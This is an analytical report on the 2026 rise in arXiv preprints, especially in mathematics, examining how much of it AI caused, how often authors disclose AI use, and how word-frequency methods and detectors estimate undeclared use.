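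Cross-listing changes the number of papers counted but hardly affects the growth rate. Nee and colleagues found 47,127 entries in the mathematics listing (up 33.5%), 42,236 distinct papers with any mathematics category (up 33.6%), and 36,126 papers with mathematics as their primary category (up 33.3%). Contaldi's exclusion of computer science also seems to make little difference, since the two studies' growth rates agree well once September is left out.

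Extending an old trend over several years magnifies small differences in its slope. When Nee and colleagues fitted their trend from 2020 instead of 2018, the excess rose from 36.8% to 62.1%. Contaldi extends his trend by only ten months, so small differences in slope affect his estimate less.

The counterfactual of 42,113 papers is 19% above the 2025 count of 35,307, while the trend growth of 7.3% would have given about 37,900. Roughly 4,200 of the papers above the trend therefore reflect a rise that mathematics shared with the comparison archives, and 5,000 are specific to mathematics. The choice of comparison matters most for estimating AI's effect, because if AI also increased physicists' output, the synthetic control treats their extra papers as something that would have happened without AI.

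Nee and colleagues therefore present 11.9% as the amount by which mathematics outgrew similar fields, not as the share of papers that AI caused. Contaldi's 26.5% has the opposite weakness, since it includes the effects of anything that changed in mathematics after November 2025. His figure is the better starting point for estimating AI's total effect, because the surge clearly reached the comparison fields too and the 11.9% leaves out that shared growth.

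### Who wrote the extra papers

The total number of names on papers can be reached in two ways, which must agree:

papers × authors per paper = authors × papers per author.

Contaldi uses this identity to split the growth between September 2025 and September 2026 into three factors. The number of distinct authors rose from 8,267 to 13,536, a factor of 1.64. Papers per author rose from 1.11 to 1.27, a factor of 1.14. Authors per paper fell from 2.33 to 2.09, which increases the number of papers by a factor of 1.12 with the other two quantities fixed. Together, the three factors roughly double the number of papers. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, more authors account for 67% of the growth, more papers per author for 18% and smaller teams for 15%.

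Data for a single month cannot show that most of the rise came from people who did not publish before, although these figures make it sound that way. Suppose 1,000 mathematicians post papers at random times, each averaging 0.2 a month. In any one month, about 181 of them post, with 1.10 papers each. If all of them double their output, about 330 post, with 1.21 papers each. The number of distinct authors rises by 82% although nobody new has joined.

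A longer window reduces the problem. Nee and colleagues counted 17.2% more authors and 33.6% more papers between January and August than in the same months a year before. By Contaldi's formula, more authors would explain about 55% of the growth in papers, and higher output per author and smaller teams would explain the rest. Some of the authors counted will still be mathematicians who usually publish less than one paper in eight months.

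arXiv puts the emphasis on prolific submitters. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that "a relatively small proportion of authors" submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Gault (2026) quotes his statement in *404 Media*, a technology news site. Contaldi disputes that such authors are the main cause in mathematics, and he is right that they account for a minority of the rise, but it is a large minority. Papers with at least one author who appeared on three or more papers that month went from 7.8% of the total in September 2025 to 23.5% a year later. That is about 1,600 of the 4,258 additional papers.

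Contaldi also reports a much smaller figure, 10.8%, from random samples of the 2026 papers that match the size of the 2025 set. He matches the sizes because a larger set contains more people who share a name, and the count treats them as one prolific author. But halving the set also removes about half of each prolific author's papers, so someone with four is typically left with two. The true concentration probably lies between 10.8% and 23.5%.

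Nee and colleagues found the same tendency over eight months. The share of authors with at least five papers rose from 2.45% to 3.80%, and the share with at least ten rose from 0.21% to 0.49%. The most prolific name appeared on 44 papers, up from 20 the year before. Among the authors with at least five papers, 267 had posted none in the same months of the previous two years, up from 90 in 2025. They may be newcomers, people returning after a gap, or people whose names are now spelled differently.

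Dietterich may still be right about the moderators' workload. The public records contain only the papers that arXiv accepted, so if someone submits ten papers and moderators reject them all, the records omit both the papers and the time moderators spent on them.

The shift towards single-author papers is easier to interpret. In mathematics, these papers made up a steady 28.8% of the total from January 2022 to November 2025, and 37.7% in September 2026. From January to September, their number grew by 70%, while the number of papers with several authors grew by 33%. In condensed matter physics, where people rarely work alone, the single-author share rose from 7.6% to 11.8%.

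If AI takes over work that a co-author used to do, such as a long calculation or a literature search, more people can finish a paper alone. The same figures could also mean that lone authors outside universities have begun to submit, or that established mathematicians now work without students and postdoctoral researchers, which would matter for the training of the next generation. The records do not give authors' career stage, and very few give an affiliation. In mathematics the shift also appears to have begun around September 2025, half a year before the break in the number of papers.

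### Theory and experiment

If AI agents caused the surge, it should be largest in fields where a researcher can finish a paper at a desk. Contaldi's figures broadly fit this. They exclude papers listed under computer science and measure growth from January to September against the same months a year earlier.

| Field | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Excess over trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.1% | 43.6% | 26.5% |
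| Statistics | 15.1% | 38.3% | 26.1% |
| Economics and finance | 22.5% | 33.9% | 17.2% |
| Quantum physics | 13.3% | 33.6% | 17.7% |
| Theoretical high-energy physics | 4.3% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| Condensed matter physics | 9.2% | 17.1% | 12.3% |
| Astrophysics | 12.1% | 14.3% | 8.8% |
| Experimental high-energy physics | 13.8% | 10.6% | 14.6% |
| Quantitative biology | 19.7% | −3.4% | −12.0% |

High-energy physics offers the cleanest comparison, because its theorists and experimenters share conferences and funders. Growth in theory preprints rose fivefold while growth in experimental preprints slowed. Both exceed their trends by the same amount, but the experimental trend is noisy and almost flat, at 1.7% a year, and the 2025 rise had already lifted the experimental counts above that trend. In later counts from Woit's *HEP-TH and AI* (2026), which exclude cross-listings, theory submissions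 over three months of 2026 were about a third higher than in previous years, and in August they were 49% higher than a year before.

A similar pattern appears within mathematics. Between the two Septembers, the number of papers grew by a factor of 2.9 in differential geometry and about 2.4 in number theory, but only 1.6 in numerical analysis and optimisation, which rely most on computation. Nee and colleagues found growth in 29 of the 30 mathematics categories for January to August, whereas a fashionable new topic would have raised only a few. The ranking of fields by growth does not match surveyed use of coding agents, which was highest among economists and social scientists and lowest among mathematicians. Contaldi suggests that what the tools can do for a field's main task matters more than how many researchers have adopted a particular product.

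Posting habits are another reason to expect a gradient on arXiv. According to ВЗГЛЯД's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026), a Russian news report on an analysis in *Nature*, about 65% of physicists and astronomers in a 2021–2022 survey planned to post most of their future papers as preprints, compared with fewer than 10% of medical researchers. *Nature* expects the most popular preprint servers to receive more than 900,000 papers in 2026, up 25% in a year, although this total counts a paper twice if it appears on two servers.

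The fall in quantitative biology is weak evidence about biology as a whole, because the category received only 249 papers in September 2026 and most biologists who post preprints use other servers. Only papers with several authors declined, by 9%, while single-author papers rose by 44%. Contaldi did not test any explanation for the decline.

Biomedical preprint counts may soon rise for a reason unrelated to AI. UA.News' *US National Institutes of Health proposes mandatory preprints*, another report based on *Nature*, describes a plan to require researchers to post a preprint of any paper the agency funds. The agency helped fund between 85,000 and 100,000 papers in 2024, and 19% of them had a preprint. Full compliance would add about 70,000 to 80,000 preprints a year, or 8 to 9% of the 2026 total.

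### Economics and the journals

The growth rate of economics preprints depends on the period measured. In his newsletter paulgp, the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham argues that there is no explosion of economics papers on arXiv. He counted papers by first submission and warned against the error that had misled Woit. Growth in economics rose from 14% a year in 2022–2024 to 19% in 2024–2026. Over the same periods, growth rose from 9% to 14% in statistics and stayed at 18% in machine learning.

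Contaldi finds growth of 34% for economics and finance in 2026, and most of the gap with Goldsmith-Pinkham's result may come from their different methods. Goldsmith-Pinkham averages over two years, which dilutes any change that happened only towards the end. Contaldi adds papers in quantitative finance and removes those with a computer science listing. The two differ less on machine learning, where Contaldi's excess is only 5.5%.

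arXiv is also not where most economists post. The dominant server is SSRN, which belongs to the publisher Elsevier and releases little data. From archived copies of its web pages, Goldsmith-Pinkham estimated that its stock of economics and finance papers had grown by about 5% a year and recently by about 10%. He considers this the weakest of his sources. Growth at the National Bureau of Economic Research, where only affiliated economists can post, rose from 5% to 9%.

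Submissions to the main journals of the American Economic Association have risen recently, but its flagship, the *American Economic Review*, still received fewer in 2025 than in 2018, so part of the recent rise may be a recovery. The submission fee increased over that period, from $200 to $300 for non-members.

*New Jisc and Elsevier report sheds light on the drivers of article growth* (Jisc and Elsevier, 2026) reports that, across science as a whole, the number of published articles grew by an average of 5.1% a year over the past half-century, to more than four million in 2025. Output rose with research spending and the number of researchers. Submissions are growing faster than publications, and journals are accepting a smaller share of them. Published articles are therefore a poor indicator of AI's effect, because editors and referees reject part of any surge in submissions. Elsevier sells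 journals, so it has an interest in how people explain the growth in articles.

### AI use and quality

These counts don't identify which papers involved AI, and Contaldi deliberately avoided AI-text detectors. About 3,970 of September's 8,203 mathematics papers, or 48%, were in excess of his trend. If AI caused all of that excess and was used in no other papers, 48% of September's papers would involve AI. The true share could be higher, because mathematicians also use AI on papers they would have written anyway. It could be lower if some of the excess has another cause. Nee and colleagues mention that authors may have changed when they submit in anticipation of new rules. Papers submitted early raise one month's count and lower a later one.

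Counts also miss work that never reaches arXiv. OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to L'Express' *IA : les mathématiciens déjà débordés*. In September, arXiv received that many mathematics preprints about every three days.

A higher count also doesn't mean that mathematicians or physicists know more. Woit looked through the August papers in theoretical high-energy physics and found no sign that they were better or more interesting, "rather the opposite". In mathematics, by contrast, he saw people getting many striking results with AI. Kevin Zhou, a commenter on Woit's February post, noticed that his local journal club had fewer papers worth discussing before he noticed that the total number of papers had grown. Throughout 2025 he also kept a folder of papers in his specialty that he thought were AI-generated, and the rate rose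 from one a month to one a week. These are the impressions of two readers, and Woit had a low opinion of theoretical high-energy physics before AI arrived.

### The cap on submissions

From 1 October 2026, arXiv limits each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, including rejected ones, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026) announced the limit on arXiv's blog, in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, as a stopgap while arXiv works out new practices and improves its moderation. She reported a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice the 20,569 of September 2024, which led to almost 9,000 support requests. Besides AI-written papers, arXiv complains of thin, narrow papers and of authors who split one study into several articles.

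The cap followed several stricter rules. Gault reports that arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author; previously, an academic email address had been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit careless AI-generated work. Physics Today reports that arXiv has also decided to require a full English version of every paper. These rules should all reduce the number of papers, so they cannot explain the surge, which might have been larger without them.

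Total submissions still rose in the first month of the cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions for October, 52% more than in October 2025. September and October 2026 both had 22 weekdays, so the rate per weekday rose by about 4% from September.

Contaldi had expected the cap to have a small effect. It can block a paper only if one of its authors has at least three that month, which by his count was true of 23.5% of September's mathematics papers. The cap would block fewer than that, since someone with three papers can still submit two of them. But it covers all of arXiv, so it also affects people his count misses, such as someone with two papers in mathematics and one in computer science.

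The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors. telescoper (2026), a blogger who writes about astronomy and open-access publishing, expects large collaborations to get round it by having different members submit. Mathematicians who work alone cannot do that, but they can hold a third paper back until the next month, combine two short papers into one, or post elsewhere. If the number of single-author mathematics papers falls after October 2026, the limit may be the cause, even if mathematicians use AI as much as before.

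## Counting the papers whose authors say they used AI

Preprint counts cannot identify the papers that involved AI, but some authors state that they used it, usually at the end of the introduction or in the acknowledgements. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, a preprint by Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), is the largest count of such statements in mathematics. It covers all 32,944 papers posted on arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 with mathematics as a primary or secondary category. Of these, 3,575 (10.9%) contain a statement that AI was used. In 1,712 (5.2%) the use was substantive, meaning that AI took part in the mathematics and not only in the wording, code or references.

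### How a language model read the papers

Jin and colleagues converted each PDF to plain text and gave it to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Terra with a questionnaire. They kept only the first and last 150,000 characters of texts longer than 300,000. This shortened 1,007 papers but probably removed few statements about AI use, which tend to appear near the beginning or end.

Eight of the questions were about what the authors had used AI for. Four tasks counted as substantive: constructing a proof, formulating a problem, formalising or verifying a result, and other help with the research. The other four were language and formatting, code and computation, literature and references, and other minor help. A paper could receive several labels. The model also listed the AI systems the authors named, the authors' institutions, and any open problems the paper addressed.

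For every answer about AI use, the model had to give a confidence score from 1 to 3 and quote the supporting passage word for word, so anyone can check a label by searching the paper for the quotation. The model only needed to understand what the authors wrote about their tools, not follow the mathematics.

Nobody has yet measured how often the model made mistakes. Jin and colleagues searched the texts for the names of AI systems, which gave about 5,000 candidate papers, and more than ten volunteers are now filling in the questionnaire by hand for a sample of them. This will show how many of the labels are wrong, for example because a paper studies ChatGPT but its authors did not use it. It will not show how many statements the model missed in the other 28,000 papers, because the volunteers don't sample those. Some authors disclose AI use without naming the system, for example by thanking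 "an AI assistant", and their papers would be among the 28,000. If the model missed a statement in 1% of those papers, the number of disclosing papers would rise by 280, or about 8%.

Elsewhere, the preprint gives the average paper's length as 1.93 pages and about 105,800 characters. That is about 55,000 characters per page, so one of the figures is clearly wrong. The error does not affect the labels for AI use, but it is a reason to wait for the validation before relying on the finer detail. The authors used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect, process and analyse the data, and say they reviewed its output.

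### What authors disclosed from March to August

Calculated from the preprint's monthly counts, disclosed AI use rose from 4.75% of papers in March to 24.14% in August, and substantive use rose from 1.39% to 14.09%.

| Month (2026) | Papers | Any disclosed use | Substantive use | Proof construction | Language and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,265 | 4.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
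| April | 5,097 | 5.5% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| May | 5,525 | 7.8% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| June | 6,106 | 9.3% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| July | 6,464 | 14.9% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| August (to the 20th) | 4,487 | 24.1% | 14.1% | 9.9% | 14.3% |

Over the whole period, language and formatting was the most common use, with 2,108 papers, followed by code and computation with 1,229 and proof construction with 1,225. Literature and references (524), formalisation and verification (427) and problem formulation (146) were far less common. Proof construction appears in 72% of the papers with substantive use and problem formulation in only 9%, so by their own account, researchers still chose most of the questions themselves.

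The disclosed uses also became more substantive. In March, 29% of the papers that disclosed AI use reported a substantive use, and in August 58% did. Over that period, the share of papers that disclosed only minor uses tripled, while the share with substantive use grew tenfold.

A smaller count supports the general picture. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026), written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports a rise from 4% in April to 25% in August. Jin and colleagues' figures for the same months are 5.5% and 24.1%. The counts differ far more on how important the help was. Abrishami finds that 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution, less than half of the 14.1% in the table, probably because the questionnaire counts any help with a proof or its verification, however small. A forecast question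 about "substantive" use could therefore resolve either way, depending on which definition it adopts.

Hendrik De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, did the other count by hand. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), he opened every new paper in two arXiv categories, classical analysis and representation theory, from 14 to 18 September. Of 152 papers, 53 (34.9%) reported using AI for the mathematics, eight (5.3%) reported only other uses such as language or figures, six (3.9%) reported using no AI, and 85 (55.9%) contained no statement about AI use.

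De Bie's 34.9% is closer than it looks to the 6.6% that Jin and colleagues' labels give for the same two categories, because their figure averages nearly six months of fast growth. If the two categories followed the general curve, about 18% of their papers would have reported substantive use in August. The overall share nearly doubled between July and August, and another doubling would bring these categories to about 36% by mid-September. De Bie's figure also comes from only 152 papers, so its margin of error is nearly 8 points. He included papers cross-listed from other fields, and his definition of mathematical use is probably broader, since it seems to cover anything beyond language, typesetting and figures.

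### Differences between subfields and countries

The ranking of subfields depends on whether one counts papers or compares shares. Combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite objects, has by far the most papers with substantive AI use, at 397. That is 27% of such papers with mathematics as their primary category, although combinatorics accounts for only 12% of all papers in that category.

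| Primary category | Papers | Substantive use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | 305 | 40 | 13.1% |
| Combinatorics | 3,382 | 397 | 11.7% |
| Number theory | 1,698 | 135 | 8.0% |
| Classical analysis | 547 | 43 | 7.9% |
| Algebraic geometry | 1,462 | 95 | 6.5% |
| Probability | 1,712 | 110 | 6.4% |
| Differential geometry | 1,254 | 49 | 3.9% |
| Optimisation and control | 2,554 | 73 | 2.9% |
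| Partial differential equations | 3,035 | 67 | 2.2% |
| Numerical analysis | 2,195 | 42 | 1.9% |

Metric geometry's lead over combinatorics is based on 40 papers and could easily be chance, but the gap between combinatorics and numerical analysis is unlikely to be. That gap may exist because combinatorics has many short, self-contained problems that a mathematician can paste into a chat window, and a proposed counterexample is often a finite object that a computer can check. Jin and colleagues point out, though, that disclosure customs may also differ between subfields, and their data cannot separate the two explanations.

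The subfields with the most disclosure are not always those whose output grew fastest. Numerical analysis and optimisation are low on both measures, and number theory is high on both. Differential geometry grew even faster than number theory but had less disclosed substantive use than mathematics as a whole. Its growth may have come mostly after August, or its authors may be less willing to disclose AI use.

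Most people who disclosed substantive use did so only once. The 1,712 papers have 2,764 distinct authors, of whom 83.6% appear on one paper and 11.4% on two. Fewer than 40 appear on five or more, and the most prolific appears on 20. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality, is 0.449 for authors and 0.606 for their 744 institutions. Many mathematicians publish only one or two papers in six months, so these figures are a poor measure of repeated use, one of the five conditions for a standard tool.

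The United States accounts for 33.7% of the substantive use and China for 32.9%, followed by the United Kingdom with 7.7% and Switzerland with 5.5%. These percentages divide each paper equally among its authors, so large teams do not count for more. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology appears on the most papers (35), followed by the University of Science and Technology of China (34) and Stanford (33). Without each country's share of all mathematics papers, these figures cannot show whether American and Chinese mathematicians use AI more than others or write more papers.

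Authors named OpenAI's systems in 60% of the papers that included an AI disclosure, Anthropic's in 22%, Google's in 9% and DeepSeek's in 2%. Many wrote only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", so their statements seldom show which model they used.

### The 717 open-problem records

In the papers with substantive use, the questionnaire produced 717 records of named open problems. The model labelled 329 of these as proved true, 181 as proved false, 93 as partially resolved, 103 as still open and 11 as unclear. So the authors claim to have settled 71% of the problems, but nobody checked the solutions for the study, and failed attempts rarely become papers.

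The date the problem was posed was available for 329 of the records. Of these, 92 concern problems posed before 2000, and 36 concern problems posed in 2026. Among the 50 oldest problems that authors claim to have fully resolved, 14 come from Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. AI users can easily find Erdős problems to try in Thomas Bloom's online database.

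Some of the 510 "resolved" records are not solutions of open problems. The oldest, from 1913, is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. Another is Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which dates from the 1950s. Both papers name Aristotle, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean, so they probably formalise existing proofs. The records also count some work more than once. One paper accounts for three of the 50 entries because it treats three Erdős problems, and two papers each report a disproof of the sum-product conjecture (a statement about adding and multiplying sets of numbers) or a version of it. The 510 records therefore count claims in papers, and the number of open problems that AI has helped to solve must be smaller.

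### Why so few journal authors disclosed

Disclosure of AI use has been far rarer in journal articles than among these mathematicians. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the rules of 5,114 leading journals and found that 3,556, about 70%, required authors to disclose AI use. It also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed the use of AI for writing in the methods or acknowledgements. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025.

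He and Bu also used word patterns to estimate how much AI-written text the papers contained. Their estimate for early 2025 was about 40 times the disclosure rate. Such estimates have errors too, but half of this one would still be about 20 times the disclosure rate. Estimated AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without a policy.

Journal policies requiring disclosure appear to have had little effect. Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with a policy, about what one would expect if policies made no difference, since 70% of the journals had one. The comparison is weak because there are so few papers and because He and Bu did not know when each journal introduced its policy, so some papers may be older than the policy.

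He and Bu suggest that authors may not disclose AI use because they don't know the rules, are unsure what counts as use, or fear that editors and colleagues will think less of them. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) put the last reason in its headline, but He and Bu did not interview any authors. Their search also missed some disclosures because a few journals collect them in the submission system or a cover letter, which readers never see.

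Medical journals that ask every author directly get more disclosures, but still few. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reposted an article from the news site MedPage Today, reports two studies. Authors disclosed AI use in 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between August 2023 and October 2025, and in 5.7% of more than 25,000 manuscripts at the BMJ Group's journals between April and November 2024. Both publishers already required disclosure when these periods began. Roy Perlis, a JAMA editor who led the first study, called the figure "absolutely underreported".

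An older check in computer science had a similar result. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's library relays an August 2025 report that up to 22% of the computer science papers in one study showed signs of AI use. Of the 200 of these that people read, only 1% disclosed it.

Abrishami (2026), in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, so biology's disclosure rate is now closer to that of mathematics. The higher rate may reflect the later date, the different customs of preprint authors, or a broader definition than that of He and Bu, who counted only help with writing. In any case, the low rates of 2023 to 2025 are a poor guide to what authors disclose now.

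### More use or more openness

The formula given earlier for mentions of a tool applies to these counts too. Here U is the share of papers whose authors used AI, r is the probability that those authors say so, and the disclosed share is then

D = U × r.

Jin and colleagues measured D, which rose about fivefold between March and August. Very different histories of U and r give exactly this rise.

| Explanation | U in March | r in March | U in August | r in August |
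|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only openness rose | 30% | 16% | 30% | 80% |
| Only use rose | 9.5% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| Both rose | 19% | 25% | 48% | 50% |

In the first row, mathematicians used AI no more in August than in March, but those who used it were five times as likely to say so. In the other two rows, nearly half of August's papers involved AI.

U cannot exceed 100%, so r cannot be lower than D. If the labels are right, at least 24% of the mathematicians who used AI for their August papers said so. He and Bu's ratio of 40 to 1 implies that only 2.5% of journal authors who used AI in early 2025 disclosed it. Either mathematicians are much more open about using AI than those authors were, or researchers in general have become more open since then.

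By De Bie's hand count, U is 40% if none of the 85 papers without a statement on AI use involved AI, and 96% if all of them did. The upper limit excludes only the six papers that explicitly state no AI was used, which is why De Bie asks authors to say so when they used none.

Growing openness is unlikely to explain the whole rise. For that, substantive use would have to have been at least 14.1% already in March, with nine in ten of those authors not reporting it. That is conceivable, but a general rise in openness should also have raised reports of minor and substantive use by similar factors, and the minor-only share tripled while the substantive share rose tenfold. However, authors may have been most embarrassed to admit using AI for proofs, in which case reports of that use would have risen most as openness grew.

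Greater openness about AI would not explain a rise in the total number of papers. Between March and July, the monthly total in Jin and colleagues' data rose by 1,199, and the number of papers disclosing AI use rose by 711. If the rise in the total is largely due to AI, as its timing suggests, then AI use rose too. It is unknown how much of the fivefold rise in D came from this increase in use.

### How rules and norms change willingness

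Several things that could affect r happened while Jin and colleagues were collecting papers. In May arXiv announced its one-year bans. According to the statement quoted by FlowingData (2026), a data and statistics blog, arXiv bans authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover remarks to its user, that they did not check what a language model had written. After the ban, arXiv will take an author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

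The ban punishes carelessness and not the use of AI, but it could still discourage disclosure, because authors who admit to using AI may expect moderators to look harder at their references. It could also encourage disclosure if authors hope that a frank statement will count in their favour. FlowingData complained that arXiv had announced the details on the social network X and not on its own site, so few authors may have known them. arXiv asks authors to report significant use of AI tools, but De Bie found no statement in more than half of the papers in his two categories, including those whose authors had nothing to report.

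The Leiden Declaration followed in June. The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* reports that 16 researchers drafted it over eight months, after a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. It asks individual mathematicians to disclose their AI use openly, and hundreds have signed it. It has no means of enforcement, but it set a norm of disclosure and gave mathematicians who wanted to disclose a respectable reason to do so.

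GPT-5.6 came out at about the same time. In Jin and colleagues' list of the 50 oldest problems, papers from July and August often name it, and earlier papers never do. Disclosed use rose by 1.6 points from May to June and by 5.5 points from June to July. The declaration might have raised r and the new model might have raised U, but we cannot separate these effects using the monthly figures.

Mathematicians also have reasons not to disclose that they used AI. *The Disclosure Tax*, an article on the website of the mathematics department at Washington University in St. Louis, describes colleagues who use AI daily and recommend it to others but hesitate to say so in a paper because they fear that readers will judge them. Some authors who did include a statement refused to tell De Bie which model they had used. Those who used AI for language editing may have innocent reasons for not mentioning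 it. De Bie thinks they often have no obligation to, though he would prefer that they did. The 14.3% of August papers that report help with language is therefore probably a serious undercount.

Requiring authors to disclose AI use does not guarantee that their disclosures will be informative. SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, required disclosure in its call for papers, but *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that the rule was too vague to be useful. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, served on the committee that chose the papers. He found that authors who broke the rule rarely faced consequences, and that few of the well-meaning ones gave enough detail to help a referee. At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to him were of low quality and relied heavily on AI. One submission's authors admitted that they had never read it.

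Kretschmer still wants disclosure to be compulsory, but he wants it to be detailed. His essay has a model disclosure statement listing four things he used GPT-5.6 Sol for, including finding examples and recalling words when he could remember only their definitions. De Bie likewise recommends stating which model was used, which lemma or section it helped with, and whether it was used for exploration, proof or review.

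Detail of this kind would also make the counts more reliable. A reader's comment on *HEP-TH and AI*, Woit's post about physics preprints, describes a 62-page preprint that claims counterexamples to a well-known conjecture in geometry. Its authors report using AI to brainstorm, raise objections and check computations. Whether the brainstorming counts as a contribution to the result depends on what came of it, which neither a person nor a language model can tell from the word "brainstorm" alone.

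### Telling the two apart

According to De Bie, Springer has told the editors of a journal he serves on that it will make AI statements compulsory for all new submissions by the end of 2026. That would be a good time to estimate r, the willingness to disclose. Mathematicians will not change how they work in the week the rule takes effect, so a sudden jump in disclosure would come almost entirely from r. If the disclosed share in a journal went from 25% to 40% within a few weeks, r beforehand was at most 25/40, or 63%, of what it was afterwards. Comparing one year with the next would not work, because use would have changed too. Some authors may also send their papers elsewhere to avoid the question.

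Revised papers allow a similar test without any new rule. Researchers could count how many papers first posted in March 2026 gained an AI statement in a later version. The work behind those papers was mostly complete in March, so added statements would mainly show that authors had become more open. If, for example, the number of these papers with a disclosure rose from 250 to 450 after revision, willingness to disclose would have risen by a factor of 1.8, provided that the authors did not use AI for the revision itself. Jin and colleagues do not say which version of each paper they read. If they read the latest, the March authors had months to add a statement and the August authors only days, so disclosure in first versions rose more steeply than the published figures show.

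A third way is to ask authors directly. De Bie wrote individually to everyone who had written any of the 152 papers, about 300 people, asking them to disclose their AI use or state that there was none. When he published his results, he had received 33 replies, and several authors had promised to add a statement in their next revision. Repeating the survey every few months with a random sample of papers that don't mention AI use would show how U and r were changing, though only roughly with so few replies. The letters may also encourage disclosure. Later counts in classical analysis or representation theory will include authors De Bie persuaded, so the next survey should draw its sample from other categories.

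## Estimating undeclared use from the text of papers

Few of the mathematicians De Bie wrote to replied, so asking authors misses most undeclared use (AI use that a paper does not mention). The papers themselves contain some evidence, because language models use certain words and sentence patterns unusually often. Researchers have used these traces to estimate the share of AI-modified text in a whole body of papers and to measure how far the frequency of certain words has risen above its earlier trend. They have also judged papers one at a time with a detector, a program that classifies a text as written by a person or by AI.

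### Word frequencies across many papers

Liang et al. (2025) estimated a single number, α, for many papers at once, without judging any one of them. They treated the text as a mixture,

observed text = (1 − α) × human text + α × AI-modified text,

where AI-modified means that a language model changed more than spelling and grammar. They counted how often each word appears in papers from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and in text that a language model had modified. The estimate of α is the value that makes the observed sentences most probable. If P(x) is the probability of a sentence x in human writing and Q(x) its probability in AI-modified writing, that means choosing α to maximise

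Σ ln[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)].

For example, if "pivotal" appears in 2% of human sentences, 12% of AI-modified ones and 4% of the sentences in a year's papers, then α, the estimated share of AI-modified sentences, is (4 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 20%. Using many words at once makes the estimate less sensitive to any one word becoming fashionable.

Liang et al. tested their method on 3,000 papers from January to 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT's release. They made mixtures with 0% to 25% AI-modified content to check whether ordinary changes in scientific English since 2020 could be mistaken for AI modification. They then analysed 1.1 million papers up to September 2024. Their highest estimates were about 22% for computer science and 9% for mathematics. These are shares of sentences, so 20% could mean that AI had modified a fifth of every paper or the whole of one paper in five.

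Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, did without a sample of AI-written text. They extended each word's trend from before ChatGPT to predict the share q of abstracts that would contain it in 2024, and compared q with the actual share p. Suppose AI helped with a share a of the abstracts, and those abstracts contain the word with probability w. Then

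p = (1 − a)q + a·w, so p − q = a(w − q).

Since w − q cannot exceed 1, a must be at least p − q. If a word should appear in 3% of abstracts and appears in 8%, AI was involved in at least 5% of them. By combining many words, Kobak and colleagues concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) looked for telltale words in the full text of papers from all fields. He estimated that AI was probably involved in more than 10% of the papers published in 2024.

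All of these figures are now out of date. The excess-vocabulary method also becomes less reliable over time, because its prediction for 2026 extends a pre-2023 trend across four years in which people have changed their vocabulary for many reasons besides AI.

### Correcting a detector's count

A detector gives each document its own score, so researchers can compare authors, subfields or months by counting flagged documents. Its count needs correcting for two kinds of error. The false-positive rate f is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, and the sensitivity s is the share of AI-written texts that it flags correctly. If the true share of AI-written texts is t, the flagged share is

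F = t·s + (1 − t)·f,

and solving for t gives

t = (F − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, published in 1978 for estimating the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect test. The calculation with "pivotal" has the same form but uses a word instead of a test.

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) shows why the false-positive rate should be measured on the type of paper being studied. Elazar and Antoniak ran the mixture method of Liang and colleagues on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when the AI share should have been about zero. The method estimated 1.9% for ordinary research papers but 13.1% for reviews, surveys and position papers, presumably because such papers already used more of the words common in language models' output. They subtracted these errors with the adjustment above. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged none of the early papers they gave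 it.

Even after the correction, the two methods gave different estimates of how fast AI use had grown. For ordinary computer science papers, the mixture method's estimate rose from 6.2% in 2023 to 18.9% in 2025, a factor of three. Pangram's rose from 2.7% to 23.3%, a factor of nearly nine. Both methods used only titles and abstracts. Their 2025 estimates are fairly close, but extending the two growth rates would give very different forecasts for 2027.

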